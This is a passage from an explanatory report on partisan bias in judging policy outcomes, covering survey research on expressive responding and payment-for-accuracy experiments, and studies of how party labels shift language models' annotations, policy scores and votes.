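The priors of 0.6 and 0.4 in the example could themselves come from prejudice. A prior is justified if it reflects how similar policies have turned out. A language model might instead have learned it from years of newspapers praising one party's programmes, and its answers would look the same. Neumark and Grijalva's work on hiring credits compares designs, so it could support a higher prior for refundable credits, but that alone wouldn't justify a higher prior for a Democrat's credit than for a Republican's.

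It is also hard to tell a biased prior from a biased reading of the evidence. Kahan, in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, locates politically motivated reasoning in the weight people give to new information. Suppose a judge starts with a prior of 0.5 for both governors but gives the same fall in unemployment a likelihood ratio of 4 for the Democrat and 1.5 for the Republican. Its verdicts are 0.80 and 0.60. A judge with priors of 0.67 and 0.43 that used a likelihood ratio of 2 for both would reach the same verdicts.

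Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by using artificial evidence with a known correct response. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, describe experiments in which participants first give a guess that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message, which may be false, saying that the true answer is above or below their guess. A message's direction gives them no reason to trust it more or less, but they tend to trust the messages that suit them. This tendency is better evidence of bias than a difference in verdicts, although people rarely receive political news in this form.

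Little and Nunnari wanted a test that worked with realistic information, so they varied the order in which people received it. A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion from the same information in any order. But someone who wants their party to be right can dismiss an awkward argument more easily if they already know which side their party is on. In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered six real ballot propositions. For each one, they saw an argument for or against it and the names of politicians who supported and opposed it, in random order.

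People's support for a policy was about 12 percentage points higher when they learned that their own party's politicians supported it and the other party's opposed it than when they learned the reverse. That was more than twice the effect of seeing an argument in favour instead of one against. Whether the politicians' names came before or after the argument made no detectable difference. So a party label can have a large effect without any sign that it distorts how people read the other evidence. Order did matter in a second study, where participants had to argue for a randomly assigned side. The assigned side moved their support by about 7 points when they learned it after reading the information, and by nearly 12 when they learned it beforehand.

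The first result doesn't rule out all partisan bias. Little and Nunnari note that wishful thinking that affects only the prior would produce no order effect, and that almost no design could detect it. They consider it less worrying in the long run because its influence shrinks as evidence accumulates. That is less reassuring for the hiring credit, since most policies never get a strong trial and the verdict continues to depend on the prior. The order test would also be hard to apply to language models, because their answers can change with the order of the options for reasons unrelated to politics.

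### Real leaders and false histories

Swapping real leaders' names can change more than the party label. Donald Trump signed a large tax cut in December 2017. If a researcher replaces his name with Barack Obama's, the question describes something that never happened. A model might correct the mistake, discount the accompanying figures, or treat the case as hypothetical. Any of these could change the score, so even a model with no preference between the parties could show a gap.

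A question can also get history wrong without naming a leader. For example, a question about what a Democratic governor of Texas did in 2019 has a false premise, because the governor was a Republican. A leader's name is also associated with much more than a party, including scandals, personality and everything else the leader did in office.

Statisticians can reassign presidential terms from one party to the other without trouble, because the growth figures stay the same whichever party gets them. *Presidents and the US Economy* (Blinder and Watson, 2016) used this method to test whether a difference in economic growth between Democratic and Republican presidents could be chance. It randomly reassigned the sixteen presidential terms from 1949 to 2013 to the two parties. Only 146 of the 11,440 possible reassignments produced a bigger gap than the real one. The American Economic Association's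 *Why does the economy do better when Democrats are in the White House?* (2016) gives an example in which Republicans might get credit for the boom of Harry Truman's second term while Democrats take the blame for the 2008 financial crisis. A language model has probably read that Truman was a Democrat, so a prompt that calls him a Republican would conflict with its training data.

Invented officials avoid the problem, as in Rudolph's experiment with hypothetical state finances. But a judge who knows only an invented governor's party must fill in the rest mostly from stereotypes. Little and Nunnari instead chose propositions that had real supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully show either party's politicians as the supporters. This works only for policies that divided both parties, though, and people may judge those less politically than a tax cut that only one party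 wanted.

### Which party has been better for the economy?

Swapping the party names is unnecessary when a question is about the parties' actual records, and equal verdicts on those records can be wrong. In March 2025, an X user asked xAI's chatbot Grok whether Republicans or Democrats had been better for the economy in the last 30 years. Grok replied that Democrats had outperformed Republicans since the Second World War, according to The Independent's *Musk’s own Grok chatbot declares Democrats better for the economy than Republicans* (2025). It gave average annual growth of 4.23% under Democrats and 2.36% under Republicans, and said that nine of the last ten recessions had started under Republicans.

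The U.S. economy has grown faster under Democratic presidents, averaging 4.33% a year against 2.54% under Republicans, according to Blinder and Watson. Of the 49 quarters the economy spent in recession, 41 came under Republicans. Growth averaged 1.94% in the year before Democrats took over and 4.25% in the year before Republicans did, so inherited growth doesn't explain the gap. Neither does control of Congress.

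But Grok answered a different question from the one the user asked. In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Determines Which Political Party Has Performed Better*, Al-Sibai noticed that Grok's figures cover the whole period since the war and seem to come almost word for word from Wikipedia. The choice of period matters because much of the gap comes from the early years. In Blinder and Watson's data, the gap is 4.07 points up to the end of Eisenhower's presidency, 2.41 up to the end of George H. W. Bush's, and 1.79 up to 2013.

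A bigger problem with "better for the economy" is that it implies the party caused the growth. Blinder and Watson could not attribute any of the gap to fiscal or monetary policy, which if anything seemed slightly more favourable to growth under Republicans. Oil shocks, productivity and defence spending explained up to 56% of the gap. In samples that began in the early 1960s, oil, productivity and growth in Europe explained up to 69%. The rest is unexplained, and policy may have played some part in it. These factors are not all pure luck, either. In PBS's *Getting lucky*, Blinder said the line between good luck and good policy is fuzzy, and gave the example of the oil shocks that followed George W. Bush's invasion of Iraq.

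The answer also depends on what someone wants from an economy. Gerber and Green use nearly the same question, which party is best able to manage the economy, as an example of one that mixes beliefs with preferences. Some voters care most about unemployment and others about interest rates. In Blinder and Watson's figures, unemployment fell by 0.8 percentage points over an average Democratic term and rose by 1.1 over a Republican one, while short-term interest rates rose under Democrats and fell under Republicans.

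Al-Sibai put the same question to Grok and got a longer reply, with the caveats that outside shocks had hit Republicans harder, that Democrats had been luckier with timing, and that Congress and the Federal Reserve made the picture less clear. Its conclusion was that "the numbers lean D". Both replies favour the Democrats, but Grok's is much closer to what Blinder and Watson found.

If growth is faster under Democrats for reasons other than policy, a judge should give their policies less credit for fast growth. The judge should not treat the growth gap as a reason to expect those policies to work better. Suppose fast growth follows a successful policy 80% of the time under either party, but also follows a useless one 60% of the time under Democrats and 40% under Republicans. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33 for a Democrat's policy and 2 for a Republican's. From a prior of 0.5 for both, fast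 growth should raise the probability that the policy worked to 0.57 for the Democrat and 0.67 for the Republican.

### Equal treatment and accuracy

Equal treatment means holding both parties to the same standard of evidence, but a model can do that and still reach verdicts that the evidence doesn't support. If it credited every governor with any fall in unemployment, swapping the party labels would show no asymmetry, but many of its verdicts would be wrong.

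A model can treat the parties equally and still reach different verdicts on them. If it counts recessions the same way for both, it will report far more under Republicans than under Democrats. Evening out the numbers to seem fair would misinform people and would mean counting differently for each party.

They do conflict when evidence about a policy is thin and party is a slightly useful clue. A judge who uses the clue will be right a little more often on average, but will mark down some governors whose policies worked because of what other members of their party did. The less informative the label is, the less accuracy a judge loses by ignoring it. Blinder and Watson found that adding the president's party to simple forecasts of economic growth would have improved them only trivially, because forecasters had too few past presidencies to estimate the gap in growth between the parties precisely.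 If even a gap of 1.79 points would have helped forecasters so little, a governor's party probably reveals very little about whether a hiring credit worked, and a model could learn more by checking whether the credit was refundable.

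## Expressive and sincere answers in surveys

More than half of the strong Democrats in Bartels's 1988 data said that inflation had got worse under Reagan, and Bartels took answers like this as evidence of what people perceived. But some may have known that inflation had fallen and not wanted to give Reagan credit. Others may not have known and picked the answer that made a Republican look bad. In either case, the survey would have exaggerated how differently Democrats and Republicans saw the economy.

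Answers like these are examples of expressive responding. *Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham, 2026) illustrates it with an imaginary Republican, Roy, who takes a survey in 2024, while the Democrat Joe Biden is president. Roy thinks Biden is doing a bad job, but what he has seen himself suggests that the economy is doing quite well. For instance, his sister had no trouble finding work after a layoff. But he answers in the survey that the economy is doing poorly.

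### Why Roy might say it

Roy might be *misreporting*, which means knowingly saying something he doesn't believe. He may want the survey to show that Republicans disapprove of Biden, or he may just enjoy giving the answer that suits his side. Researchers also call this partisan cheerleading.

He might instead believe his answer when he gives it. People seldom already have an opinion about the unemployment rate, so they form one from whatever comes to mind when asked, and partisanship can affect what comes to mind. Through this process, called *congenial inference*, Roy goes from thinking "Biden is doing a bad job" to concluding that the economy must be bad, without thinking of his sister.

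Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, add the more innocent possibility that people use party to make an honest guess. Someone who doesn't know what happened to inflation in the 1980s may still know that Reagan was a Republican. A voter who thinks Republicans usually govern well will then guess that inflation fell, and a voter who thinks the opposite will guess that it rose. Both are trying to be accurate, like a judge who relies on a prior because a question about a hiring credit leaves out the details.

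The explanation matters because people also make political judgements outside surveys. If Roy is misreporting, he knows that the economy is doing well and can take that into account when he votes. If he is making a congenial inference, he probably makes the same one when he argues with his sister or votes. In that case, a survey method that got him to think more evenly would describe his memories more accurately but would be a worse guide to his everyday judgements.

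Graham argues that the distinction matters most for broad judgements such as how well the economy is doing, which require people to weigh many things they have seen and heard. Deciding whether a hiring credit worked is a judgement of this kind. The distinction matters much less for the old question of whether partisanship is a perceptual screen, since misreporting and congenial inference both make people's perceptions look more partisan than they are. (Whether either explanation could apply to a language model is a separate question.)

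### Paying for correct answers

The most popular way to detect expressive responding is to pay a random half of respondents for correct answers and see whether Democrats and Republicans move closer together. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, worked out what payment should do before trying it. (A journal published the study in 2015.) In their model, a respondent chooses between two answers, one flattering to each party, and values each answer at:

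value = (1 + I) × p + c

Here p is the probability the respondent assigns to an answer being correct, I is the payment, and 1 is the satisfaction of telling the truth. The pleasure of cheering for a party, c, counts only for the answer that flatters the respondent's own side. The respondent gives that answer if c is at least (1 + I) × (1 − 2p), where p is the probability they assign to the flattering answer being correct.

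Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 30% chance that inflation rose under Reagan. Without payment, she will say that it rose if her c is at least 0.4. A payment worth as much to her as telling the truth (I = 1) raises that threshold to 0.8, so if her c is 0.6, the payment changes her answer from "rose" to "fell". But if she thinks the two answers are equally likely, the threshold is zero however much the researchers pay, because cheering doesn't lower her chance of being right. A gap between the parties can therefore persist despite payment even if nobody sincerely believes the partisan answer.

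The first experiment ran in October 2008 and included 419 people who identified with a party. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each question. In the paid group, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, worth about 17 cents per answer by the researchers' estimate. On the eight questions where unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly disagreed, the two parties' average answers differed by 11.8% of the scale among unpaid respondents and 5.3% among paid respondents.

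In a second experiment in 2012, Bullock and colleagues paid between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, and the gap fell from 14.5% to 5.8%. They offered another group the same amount for a correct answer, or a fifth to a third of it for choosing "don't know". This group chose "don't know" 48% of the time, and the gap fell to 2.8%. For a question about the change in unemployment under George W. Bush, these averages imply that unpaid Democrats and Republicans would differ by 0.9 percentage points, and those offered both payments by 0.2.

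Part of the final decrease comes from the scoring, because the researchers gave every "don't know" the same position on the scale, whichever party the respondent supported. But respondents chose "don't know" voluntarily, even though a correct answer would have paid three to five times as much, so many of them must have known that they didn't know the answer. Bullock and Lenz argue that research on partisan differences has given too little attention to this lack of confidence, and that ordinary surveys may make the public look surer of its facts than it is.

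Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) counted errors instead of measuring the distance between the parties. In 2004, when Republicans held the White House and Congress, underestimating the unemployment rate was a *congenial* error for a Republican, because it made their party look better, and an uncongenial one for a Democrat. According to Bullock and Lenz, congenial errors were 12 percentage points more common than uncongenial ones when respondents weren't paid. Offering $1 or $2 for each correct answer halved the difference to 6 points. The payments improved overall accuracy in only one of the two experiments, which slightly weakens the idea that people had known the truth all along.

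Payment can also lead people to look up the answers, which would bring the parties' answers closer together without revealing what anyone believed. Bullock and colleagues therefore set a time limit and included obscure questions, such as one about when Bangladesh became independent. Paid respondents did no better on these than unpaid ones, so they probably weren't looking up answers.

Respondents might also say whatever they think the researchers believe. If paid Republicans were giving the answers they thought liberal professors wanted, payment should narrow the gap most on questions whose correct answer favours Democrats. Bullock and Lenz checked the seven questions in these experiments whose correct answer clearly favoured one party. The gap fell by 7 points when the answer favoured Democrats and by 12 when it favoured Republicans.

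A harder problem is that paying respondents for correct answers should reduce both misreporting and congenial inference. Payment gives them a reason to be honest, but also a reason to think longer and recall more evidence. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood tried telling respondents about the payment only after they had read the question, when any biased thinking had presumably already happened. This works only once per survey, because respondents then expect to be paid for the next question too. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let respondents choose what information to consult before answering. Payment didn't change what they chose, which counts against one form of congenial inference and makes misreporting a more likely explanation.

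### Asking in a different way

A cheaper method is to ask people to answer honestly or accurately, or to have them promise to. Prior, Sood and Khanna told some respondents that accurate answers were important to the researchers. They report that this cut partisan differences by about half, as payment did. They concluded that many partisans treat questions about economic facts as questions of opinion unless something motivates them to do otherwise.

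A request gives respondents little reason to cheat or to guess what the researchers believe, so a change in their answers is easier to trust. But like payment, it could work by making people more honest or by making them think harder. It is also a weak treatment. Adam Berinsky found no clear effect from such brief requests in two studies, which could mean that his respondents were sincere or that they ignored the requests.

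Another technique is based on the idea that people sometimes use a survey question to express an opinion it didn't ask for. David Gal and Derek Rucker give the example of a diner at a restaurant with terrible food and excellent service. If asked only about the service, the diner may call it terrible to complain about the food, but will rate the service more fairly after a chance to rate the food. Omer Yair and Gregory Huber applied this idea to partisans' judgements of how physically attractive people were. They let some respondents express their partisan views first, and Bullock and Lenz report that partisan differences in the ratings then shrank.

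Unlike payment, this method gives people no new reason to think carefully, so it should mainly reduce misreporting. A survey about the hiring credit could let people rate the governor before asking what happened to unemployment. But the extra question might remind voters of everything they dislike about the governor. Earlier studies found that partisan gaps can be larger on factual questions asked right after one about vote choice, so asking for the rating first could also widen the partisan gap. The extra question might also clarify what the researchers mean, because a voter who has just rated the governor may realise that the next question is only about unemployment.

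Graham reanalysed the data from five articles that used this technique and found less support for it than the original studies suggest, with consistent evidence of expressive responding in only one. The studies of attractiveness and dating, all by Yair and Huber, provided some of the weakest evidence overall, though their own analysis had concentrated on particular subgroups. The extra question may work only if it closely matches what people want to say. When Graham and Yair asked people to sort statements into facts and opinions, partisans tended to label opinions as facts if they agreed with them. They did so less when they could first say whether they agreed with each statement.

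A *list experiment* lets people reveal a belief without stating it. One group sees a list of statements and says how many they believe, but not which ones. Another group sees the same list with one statement added. If the averages are 1.80 and 2.17, about 37% of people believe the added statement. Berinsky used this method to measure belief in the false rumour that Barack Obama is a Muslim. Bullock and Lenz report that 37% of Republicans believed it according to his list experiment, while 44% agreed with it when asked directly. Apparently, 7% of Republicans said they believed the rumour when they did not.

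Anonymity gives people no obvious reason to think harder, so a gap between the two figures would point to misreporting rather than congenial inference. But this method estimates beliefs so imprecisely that a 7-point difference is small, and Graham's reanalysis found no evidence of expressive responding in any single list experiment. That lack of evidence doesn't prove that people are sincere, because some may hold the belief but admit it only anonymously while others claim to hold it only in public, and the two groups would cancel out. The other statements on the list can also affect answers, for example by making people angry.

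Berinsky also offered some respondents a chance to finish the survey five minutes early if they denied the rumour that Obama was a Muslim. Among Republicans given this offer, 42% still said that he was. Extrapolating from a face-to-face study, Bullock and Lenz estimate that the saved time was worth about $3, which would be more than most of the payment experiments offered.

Some false political beliefs appear to be sincere. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, found that nearly everyone who endorsed the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election seemed to believe it, though only about half of the believers were confident. They encouraged honesty in two ways, ran a list experiment, gave respondents two chances to express related feelings, and offered them two opportunities to bet on predictions that followed from the claim. Because these methods have different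 weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than any one of them would be.

### Questions with an obvious or recorded answer

Donald Trump claimed that his inauguration in January 2017 drew a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's, though his crowd was plainly smaller. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people a photograph of each crowd and asked which had more people. About 15% of Republicans chose the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Bullock and Lenz, who group respondents by vote instead of party, report 15% of Trump voters and 2% of Clinton voters.

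Congenial inference is an unlikely explanation because respondents could see the answer and didn't need to recall anything. This makes the study some of the best evidence that partisans sometimes knowingly give false answers. If the 4% rate among Democrats roughly reflects careless answering, about 11% of Republicans were misreporting. But the method works only when researchers can safely assume that nobody sincerely holds the belief, and they rarely can. Graham found only two articles that used it, both about the same crowds. The method could not work for the hiring credit, since people can sincerely believe that the credit created jobs or that it didn't.

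Schaffner and Cameron Roche found a less clear case in economic news. A month before the 2012 presidential election, the government announced a large drop in the unemployment rate. Republicans then became more likely to say that unemployment had increased. Bullock and Lenz think most of this shift was cheerleading, though they concede that the good news could have led some Republicans to search their memories for bad news.

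Researchers can also check answers against official records. Republican politicians attacked postal voting during the 2020 campaign, and Enrijeta Shino, Daniel Smith and Laura Uribe later asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person. Some might have misremembered, so Graham's reanalysis kept only people who had voted the same way in all four elections on record, which makes forgetting a much less plausible explanation. This method only works where such records exist, and there are no official records of what voters privately think of a hiring credit.

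### What the studies show together

Graham obtained the raw data for 44 American studies from 25 articles and preprints, and analysed them all in the same way. They cover 242 questions, counting a question again each time a new study used it, and about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. He coded every answer from 0 (the most Democratic option) to 1 (the most Republican) and, for most of the techniques, estimated:

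answer = β₀ + β₁ × Republican + β₂ × Treatment + β₃ × (Republican × Treatment) + error

"Republican" is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats, and "Treatment" is 1 for people who received the payment, request or other treatment being tested. β₁ is the gap between the parties without the treatment, and β₃ is how much the treatment changes that gap. Suppose untreated Democrats average 0.40 and untreated Republicans 0.59, while treated Democrats average 0.42 and treated Republicans 0.56. Then β₁ is 0.19, and β₃ is −0.05 because the gap has shrunk to 0.14.

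Those averages are invented, but they match Graham's overall result. The typical gap was about 19% of the scale without treatment and 14% with it. The average β₃ was −0.047, with a standard error of 0.007, so the treatments removed about 25% of the measured bias. Of the 48 estimates of β₃, 39 were negative and 20 were statistically significant. Graham notes that some treatments may have been too weak to remove all the expressive responding, in which case its true share of the bias is higher.

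The partisan gap was modest without treatment. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on which answers should be higher and which lower, even though researchers had chosen the questions because they expected partisan bias. Across the 242 questions, the two parties' average answers had a correlation of 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it. The large gap over inflation in 1988 was unusual. Bullock and Lenz cite an analysis by Sood of similar questions from 1988 to 2008, in which the average gap was 15% of the maximum and the gap over inflation was at a high point in 1988.

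Of the widely used techniques, payment had the largest average effect, with 23 treatments reducing the gap by about 0.06, or a third. Requests and unasked questions reduced it by only about 0.02, and list experiments had no detectable effect. The inauguration photographs and the Florida voting records gave strong evidence, but from very few studies. Payment may do more because it is a stronger motive to tell the truth, or because it also encourages people to look things up. If payment worked only as a motive, larger payments should reduce the gap more, but there is little evidence that they do. In the 2012 experiment by Bullock and colleagues, $1 reduced the gap by 80% and 10 cents by 56%, but 75 cents reduced it less than 10 cents did.

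Evidence of expressive responding was among the strongest for economic conditions, guns and immigration, and weakest for Covid-19, dating and stereotypes about the parties. These comparisons are tentative because most studies covered a single topic and only four of the 44 used more than one of the six main techniques. Expressive responding may look especially common on economic questions partly because researchers often pay for answers to them.

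Misreporting and congenial inference should both be more common among strong partisans, who care more about their party, and among educated people, who are more likely to know which answer favours which party. Graham also tested for these patterns and found no clear sign of either. The treatments removed 17% of the gap among people who only lean towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones. On a second measure, which scores how congenial each answer is, the reduction was 0.058 among people with no education beyond high school and 0.043 among those with graduate degrees. This difference is the opposite of the prediction, but it could be due to chance.

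Honest guessing might explain the result for education, because people who know little about the economy have the most reason to rely on their opinion of the president's party. It explains the result for strong partisans less well, who should trust their own party's record most. Graham concludes that researchers know some people misreport but don't know how much of the gap this explains.

He did find a difference by race. On the same measure of congenial answers, the treatments removed nearly a third of the bias among white respondents but less than a tenth among Black respondents, who gave more congenial answers than white respondents without treatment. A survey without the treatments could therefore underestimate how much the two groups differ in sincere partisan bias.

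### Betting on the economy

Many payment experiments ask about figures that already exist, so respondents can look them up. Graham avoided this problem in *Expressive Responding and the Economy* (2025) by asking people to predict figures that the government had not yet released. The experiment took place in April and May 2025, soon after the parties' views of the economy had reversed with Trump's return to office. PsyPost reports that more than 2,800 American adults predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation. A random group could earn $2 for a correct prediction.

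If the change after the election had been mostly cheerleading, the prospect of $2 should have brought Republicans' and Democrats' answers closer together. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats without payment and 0.38 more positive with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Graham counted only whether people expected each figure to improve, worsen or stay the same, payment made no difference to the gap.

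Payment did make people try harder. They spent longer on the questions and were more likely to leave the survey window, apparently to look for information. Graham also asked them to write down their thoughts before predicting, and paid and unpaid respondents reasoned in much the same way. The result therefore counts against congenial inference as well as misreporting. He concluded that the partisan gap was mostly genuine but said the experiment couldn't rule out small effects.

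Another reason for caution comes from the model by Bullock and colleagues. Paying for correct answers has little effect on people who think the partisan answer is as likely to be right as any other, and hardly anyone knows what next quarter's growth will be. A Democrat with no idea could enjoy predicting a slump without expecting to lose money by it. Also paying for "don't know" answers would help separate these people from those who really expected a slump.

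In a preliminary paper, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about inflation. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and about 1,000 in March 2025, including roughly half of the original group. Among respondents who weren't paid for accuracy, Democrats' average forecast of inflation over the next year rose from 1.72% to 11.62% after the change of president, while Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%, which would mean falling prices. Paying respondents for accuracy reduced the gap between the two parties' distributions of forecasts by about 70%.

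Differences between the two experiments could explain much of the conflict, but nobody has yet run both designs on the same people. Rholes and Wabitsch offered up to $10, depending on how close a forecast came, while Graham paid $2 and only for a correct answer. A forecaster with a rough idea of inflation has more reason to be careful if a near miss also pays. Rholes and Wabitsch also measured the gap across the whole distribution of forecasts, where extreme answers count for a lot. Unpaid Democrats gave an average forecast of 11.62%, so some of them probably gave very high numbers. Payment might discourage those answers without changing whether people were broadly hopeful or gloomy.

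Rholes and Wabitsch also showed everyone the same forecasts from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and measured how much people revised their own. Unpaid Democrats and Republicans seemed to learn differently from these forecasts, which researchers usually take as a sign that partisans weigh evidence unequally. Among paid participants, the difference largely disappeared, mainly because paid Democrats revised their forecasts less than unpaid Democrats did. An apparent bias in how people use evidence can thus come partly from careless or expressive answers they gave before seeing it.

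*Motivated Forecasts* (2025), a study of Argentina's presidential elections, reports that telling people the correct current economic figures did not significantly change the partisan gap in their forecasts, but did reduce the effect of paying for accuracy. Perhaps payment works partly by getting people to think about the current state of the economy, which they have less need to do once someone has told them the figures.

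### Whether the paid answer is the real one

Malka and Adelman (2022) argue in *Expressive Survey Responding* that the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters is limited and ambiguous. A Democrat who says that inflation rose under Reagan may change the answer for a dollar. Some commentators take the paid answer as the real belief and call this good news for democracy, because people who know the truth can vote on it. Malka and Adelman disagree, arguing that people often give up a congenial claim easily because it was only one of many ways to justify a loyalty that doesn't change.

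On this view, a governor's supporter who says unemployment fell a lot after the hiring credit doesn't support the governor for that reason. If payment gets the supporter to admit that it fell only a little, they can say instead that it would have risen under anyone else, and still vote the same way. Malka and Adelman conclude that the urge to express a political commitment is central to American politics and not just an error in surveys, because people also act on it. They think Trump supporters who say the 2020 election was stolen without really meaning it will still act on their commitment to him.

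The voting data can support either side. In the 2008 experiment by Bullock and colleagues, an unpaid respondent whose factual answers were one standard deviation more favourable to Democrats was 22 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Obama. Among paid respondents, the figure was 13 points. Bullock and colleagues take this to mean that cheerleading exaggerates how much factual beliefs affect votes. In a 2019 review, Iyengar and colleagues disagree. Because unpaid answers predict votes better, they suggest that payment may just lead respondents to give answers they don't believe.

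Graham replies that an answer can predict behaviour well without accurately measuring belief. Someone who doesn't believe the election was stolen should not count as a believer just because they act like one. This seems right if the aim is to count how many people believe something. A person's party also predicts their vote very well, but it doesn't measure what they believe about inflation. Graham does accept that if unpaid answers come from congenial inference, they may be closer than paid ones to the judgements people make in real life. Researchers can't yet tell how often unpaid answers come from such inference.

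Evidence from people's behaviour is mixed on whether they mean their survey answers. If Democrats really expect the economy to do better under a Democrat, they should spend more after their candidate wins. In 2009, Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber found this pattern in state tax receipts, but Mary McGrath later traced it mainly to unusual data from one state in one year. Bullock and Lenz think this suggests that people are cheerleading for their party, at least when they give their views of the economy. Other behaviour suggests that people mean what they say. Republicans were less likely to enrol in insurance under the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law, and mutual fund managers put more money into companies run by people of their own party, even though this lowered their returns.

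Questions about the whole country may be especially prone to partisan answers. Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) compared questions in Gallup's daily surveys and found that those about society were the most likely to become politicised, while those about personal finances were less likely to. A question about whether a state's policy worked is about society, and most voters have little personal experience to check their answer against.

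Researchers also can't easily pay people to answer this question correctly. They can pay for correct answers about the unemployment rate, because an official figure exists, but no such figure shows how much of the fall the hiring credit caused or how much credit the governor deserves. In Bisgaard's experiments, partisans accepted the same economic news and then disagreed about who was responsible for it. Payment might get both parties to agree that unemployment fell by 1.2 points, but the governor's opponents might still say that it was falling everywhere.

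## What party labels do to language models' judgements

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test like the one on the hiring credit, which swaps the party label on a policy and asks a model how well the policy worked. Some researchers have asked models how well real policies turned out, but haven't changed the party label. Others have changed the label but asked about something else, such as what a statement means or how to vote on a motion.

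### Verdicts on real presidents

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) is the study closest to this report's question. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev had five chatbot configurations (three versions of Claude, one of Gemini and one of Mistral) score 40 actions by the last four US administrations. They scored each action from −5 to +5 for its effect on the American population over the following 50 years. Vasilyev instructed them to rely on empirical evidence and to keep each score separate from their overall view of the administration.

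Obama's actions averaged +2.65, Biden's +2.04, Trump's first-term actions −0.67 and his second-term actions −2.95. All five configurations ranked the administrations in this order. When two configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs only about 4% of the time.

The presidents did different things, so these large gaps don't measure partisan asymmetry. Trump's scores could be lower because his actions did more harm, because the models learned the same mistakes from similar training data, or because they mark down whatever he does. Vasilyev did not test whether naming the administration changes a score, and notes that agreement between models doesn't make them right. Claude Opus 5 also helped pick the actions, which may have affected the results. Hiding the presidents' names wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a model can usually recognise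 a famous decision without them.

Vasilyev also found that Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in September, for no documented reason. At its higher effort setting, it gave 14% of the actions a score of zero on those days, compared with less than 3% on other days. A researcher who ran a label swap through an ordinary chat window, asking about a Democrat that week and a Republican the next, could have found a difference that had nothing to do with party.

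*Left Leaning Models* (2025) comes close in another way, by having models score economic policies alongside forecasts of unemployment, growth and five other outcomes. But it studies which kinds of policy models prefer, and it uses forecasts rather than actual results.

### Austrian party names on identical statements

The clearest early result on party labels comes from *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), which repeated an experiment by Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer. In the original experiment, ten people classified 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. Some statements carried a randomly chosen party name, so that "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might begin "We Greens" or "We Social Democrats". People read statements more positively when they carried the name of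 the left-wing Greens, and more negatively when they carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). The names of the two centrist parties made no difference.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers showed two ChatGPT models and two of Meta's Llama models the same statements with each party's name in turn and with no name. The Greens' name made a model 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and the centre-left Social Democrats' name made it 6.7 points more likely. The FPÖ's name made a model 17.2 points more likely to call a statement negative. The name of the centre-right People's Party had a smaller negative effect.

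In the journal version, *LLMs as annotators* (2025), Vallejo Vera and Driggers also told the models not to take the party into account. The party names still affected the answers, and the positive effect of the two left-leaning names grew slightly. A researcher therefore can't remove a label's effect just by telling the model to ignore it.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affect models more than people. Centrist names moved the models but not the human coders, which supports this. The size of the difference is less certain. When the same statistical method is applied to both in the 2024 version, the Greens' name makes a positive reading 22 points more likely for people and 46 points more likely for models. But the 46-point figure comes from the same answers as the 13.9-point figure, and differs because it adjusts for the content of each statement. Models also answer much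 more consistently than a group of ten people, which can make a shift on a borderline statement look larger in this kind of analysis.

The models may not have been wrong to use party names. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example of a politician who says we should "take care of the situation with the immigrants". This could mean helping them or removing them, and the speaker's party is a good clue to which. The models seem to have used party names to interpret ambiguous statements like this, since the statements they had labelled neutral without a name were the most likely to change. With the Social Democrats' name added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. Human coders changed about as many in each direction.

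The effect also depended on the subject. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements on mostly less divisive issues, they found no systematic difference between the parties. This suggests that the models relied on expectations about where each party stands on immigration, rather than simply favouring certain parties. Such expectations seem to have been less useful on subjects that didn't divide the parties. A hiring credit divides the parties less than immigration does, so party expectations might have little effect on how models judge one. But the models in this experiment judged what statements meant, not whether a policy had succeeded.

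*Polistemics* gives more recent evidence that party matters most when the text is unclear or incomplete. It tested how well GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash reported parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. When the evidence was clear, the models scored between 94% and 99% for every German party. The gaps between parties were larger when the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory. With no evidence, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its score for the other parties, largely because it answered from memory when it should have answered that the position was unknown.

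Hiding the parties' names had mostly small effects in *Polistemics*. When the evidence was vague, it slightly improved the models' accuracy and how well they expressed uncertainty for most parties, but made both worse for BSW, a new German party. These scores measure how faithfully a model reports a position, so a low score doesn't mean the model dislikes the party. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the models used the party's name to fill in missing facts.

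### Votes, virtues and vices

A party's name can also change whether a model supports a proposal. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on motions from three countries, including the Netherlands and Spain. It attributed each motion to each party in turn and compared the models' votes with their votes on the same motion with no party named. Increases in support were mostly small or moderate, while decreases were stronger and more consistent. In all three countries, GPT-4o-mini was markedly less willing to support motions attributed to right-wing parties.

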